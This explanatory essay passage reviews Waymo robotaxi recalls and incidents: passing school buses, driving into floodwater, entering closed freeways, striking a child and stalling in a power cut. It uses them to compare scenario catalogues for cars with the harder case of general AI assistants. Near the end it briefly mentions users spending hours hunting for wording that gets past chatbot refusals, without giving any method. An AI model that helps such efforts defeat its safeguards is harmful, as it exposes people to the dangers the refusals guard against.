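US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into reports that Waymo's cars were passing such buses. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, November 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

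Waymo recalled its software in December 2025. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson's *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the regulator's filing, the recall was dated December 10, and Waymo had finished updating the cars on November 17.

The defect was that a car could slow down or stop, then pass a bus too early. The car had reacted to something, so the kind of situation was not missing. The right moment to move depends on a sequence of events, such as the lights going out and the last child reaching the sidewalk, and covering arrays handle sequences badly.

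The repair also seems to have been incomplete. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 vehicles to check whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. Those incidents show that the update didn't end the violations. But nearly all of the inquiry took place after November 2025, and the regulator hasn't published the total count, so outsiders can't compare the rates before and after. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behavior around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board is also looking into the matter.

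### Floods, road works and a child

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into a creek (Ferrell, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxi fleet after one drove into Texas floodwaters*). Waymo then recalled 3,791 vehicles because, on roads with higher speed limits, a car that had detected standing water might slow down without stopping (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*).

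Here too, the car had some response to this kind of situation, but it did not correctly distinguish a puddle from a flood. According to the recall, the fault lay in how the car handled the combination of standing water and a fast road. Waymo first restricted where and when its cars drove, by tightening its weather limits and changing its maps on the day of the incident.

Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* describes the closest case to a missing kind of situation, a recall of 3,871 vehicles. Waymo's cars had driven onto closed stretches of freeway at least 13 times, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. The company took its cars off freeways while it worked on an update to help them detect and avoid construction zones. The European list had included road works years earlier, so the industry knew of this kind of situation, but the planned update suggests that Waymo's cars couldn't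 reliably recognize it on freeways. Scenario researchers had also covered temporary changes to the road less than any other layer.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6, which removes about seven-eighths of the energy of the impact. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle is a familiar scenario, but the car still needs distance to stop. With the half-second delay and hard braking of the cut-in example, it needs about 7.4 m from 17 miles an hour, but only about 3.5 m from 10. So the main question may be whether the car should already have been driving more slowly past double-parked vehicles near a school. NHTSA is investigating.

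Many cars together can cause problems that don't appear in any single-car scenario. Waymo cars stalled during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. A dark traffic light is an ordinary kind of situation, and a car that is unsure what to do there can reasonably stop and ask a remote worker for help. One car tested at one dark light would pass. But if a whole district loses power, hundreds of cars may ask for help at once, and each blocks the road while it waits.

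None of these cases involved a kind of situation that engineers had never thought of. This gives some support to closure in driving, but recalls and news reports are a biased sample, because people notice a failure more easily when they already have a rule for it. The cases are less favorable to uptake and combination. They don't show whether Waymo's cars crash more or less often than human drivers, because none of the counts includes the miles driven.

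### Limits that a road provides

Driving has several advantages for anyone who wants a finite catalogue, and an assistant that answers questions on any subject lacks most of them.

A robotaxi company can choose its operational design domain. Riedmaier and colleagues describe a staged introduction, in which a car starts on a few hundred meters or a few kilometers of road, in good visibility and with a trained safety driver, and its makers widen the domain as they gather evidence. They consider this approach promising for a city district but unsuitable for approving a car that can drive anywhere. A general-purpose assistant open to the public is more like the car that can drive anywhere, since its users choose the subject, the language and the documents it reads.

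The boundary isn't perfectly sharp even on the road. Zhang and colleagues know of no method that completely defines an operational design domain, and a road inside Waymo's domain in the morning can be under water by evening. Waymo could respond by redrawing its map, but a chatbot developer who wants to exclude dangerous chemistry has to recognize it in every wording, which is the problem the exclusion was meant to avoid.

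Physical limits also make the problem smaller. A car acts mainly by steering, braking and accelerating, and other vehicles can't appear from nowhere or stop instantly. That is why one formula could sort more than 100,000 cut-ins. No similar formula exists for the harm that a paragraph of advice can do, which depends on who reads it and what they do next. An AI agent can also work on a task for days, while a traffic scenario lasts seconds and it is usually clear at once whether the car has failed.

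Stopping is often a safe response when an automated car can't tell what to do, although the stalled cars in San Francisco show that it has downsides. A chatbot can refuse a request, but that doesn't help a parent whose child has swallowed pills. Few drivers try to make a robotaxi crash, whereas some users spend hours looking for wording that gets past a chatbot's refusals. The frequencies of situations in ordinary traffic are therefore a better guide to what a car will face than ordinary conversations are to what a chatbot will face.

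Some developers can partly limit the situations an assistant must handle, as a road does for a car. A bank could limit its chatbot to questions about its own accounts and pass everything else to a person. This would make the chatbot less useful, just as Waymo's service became less useful when it took its cars off the freeways.
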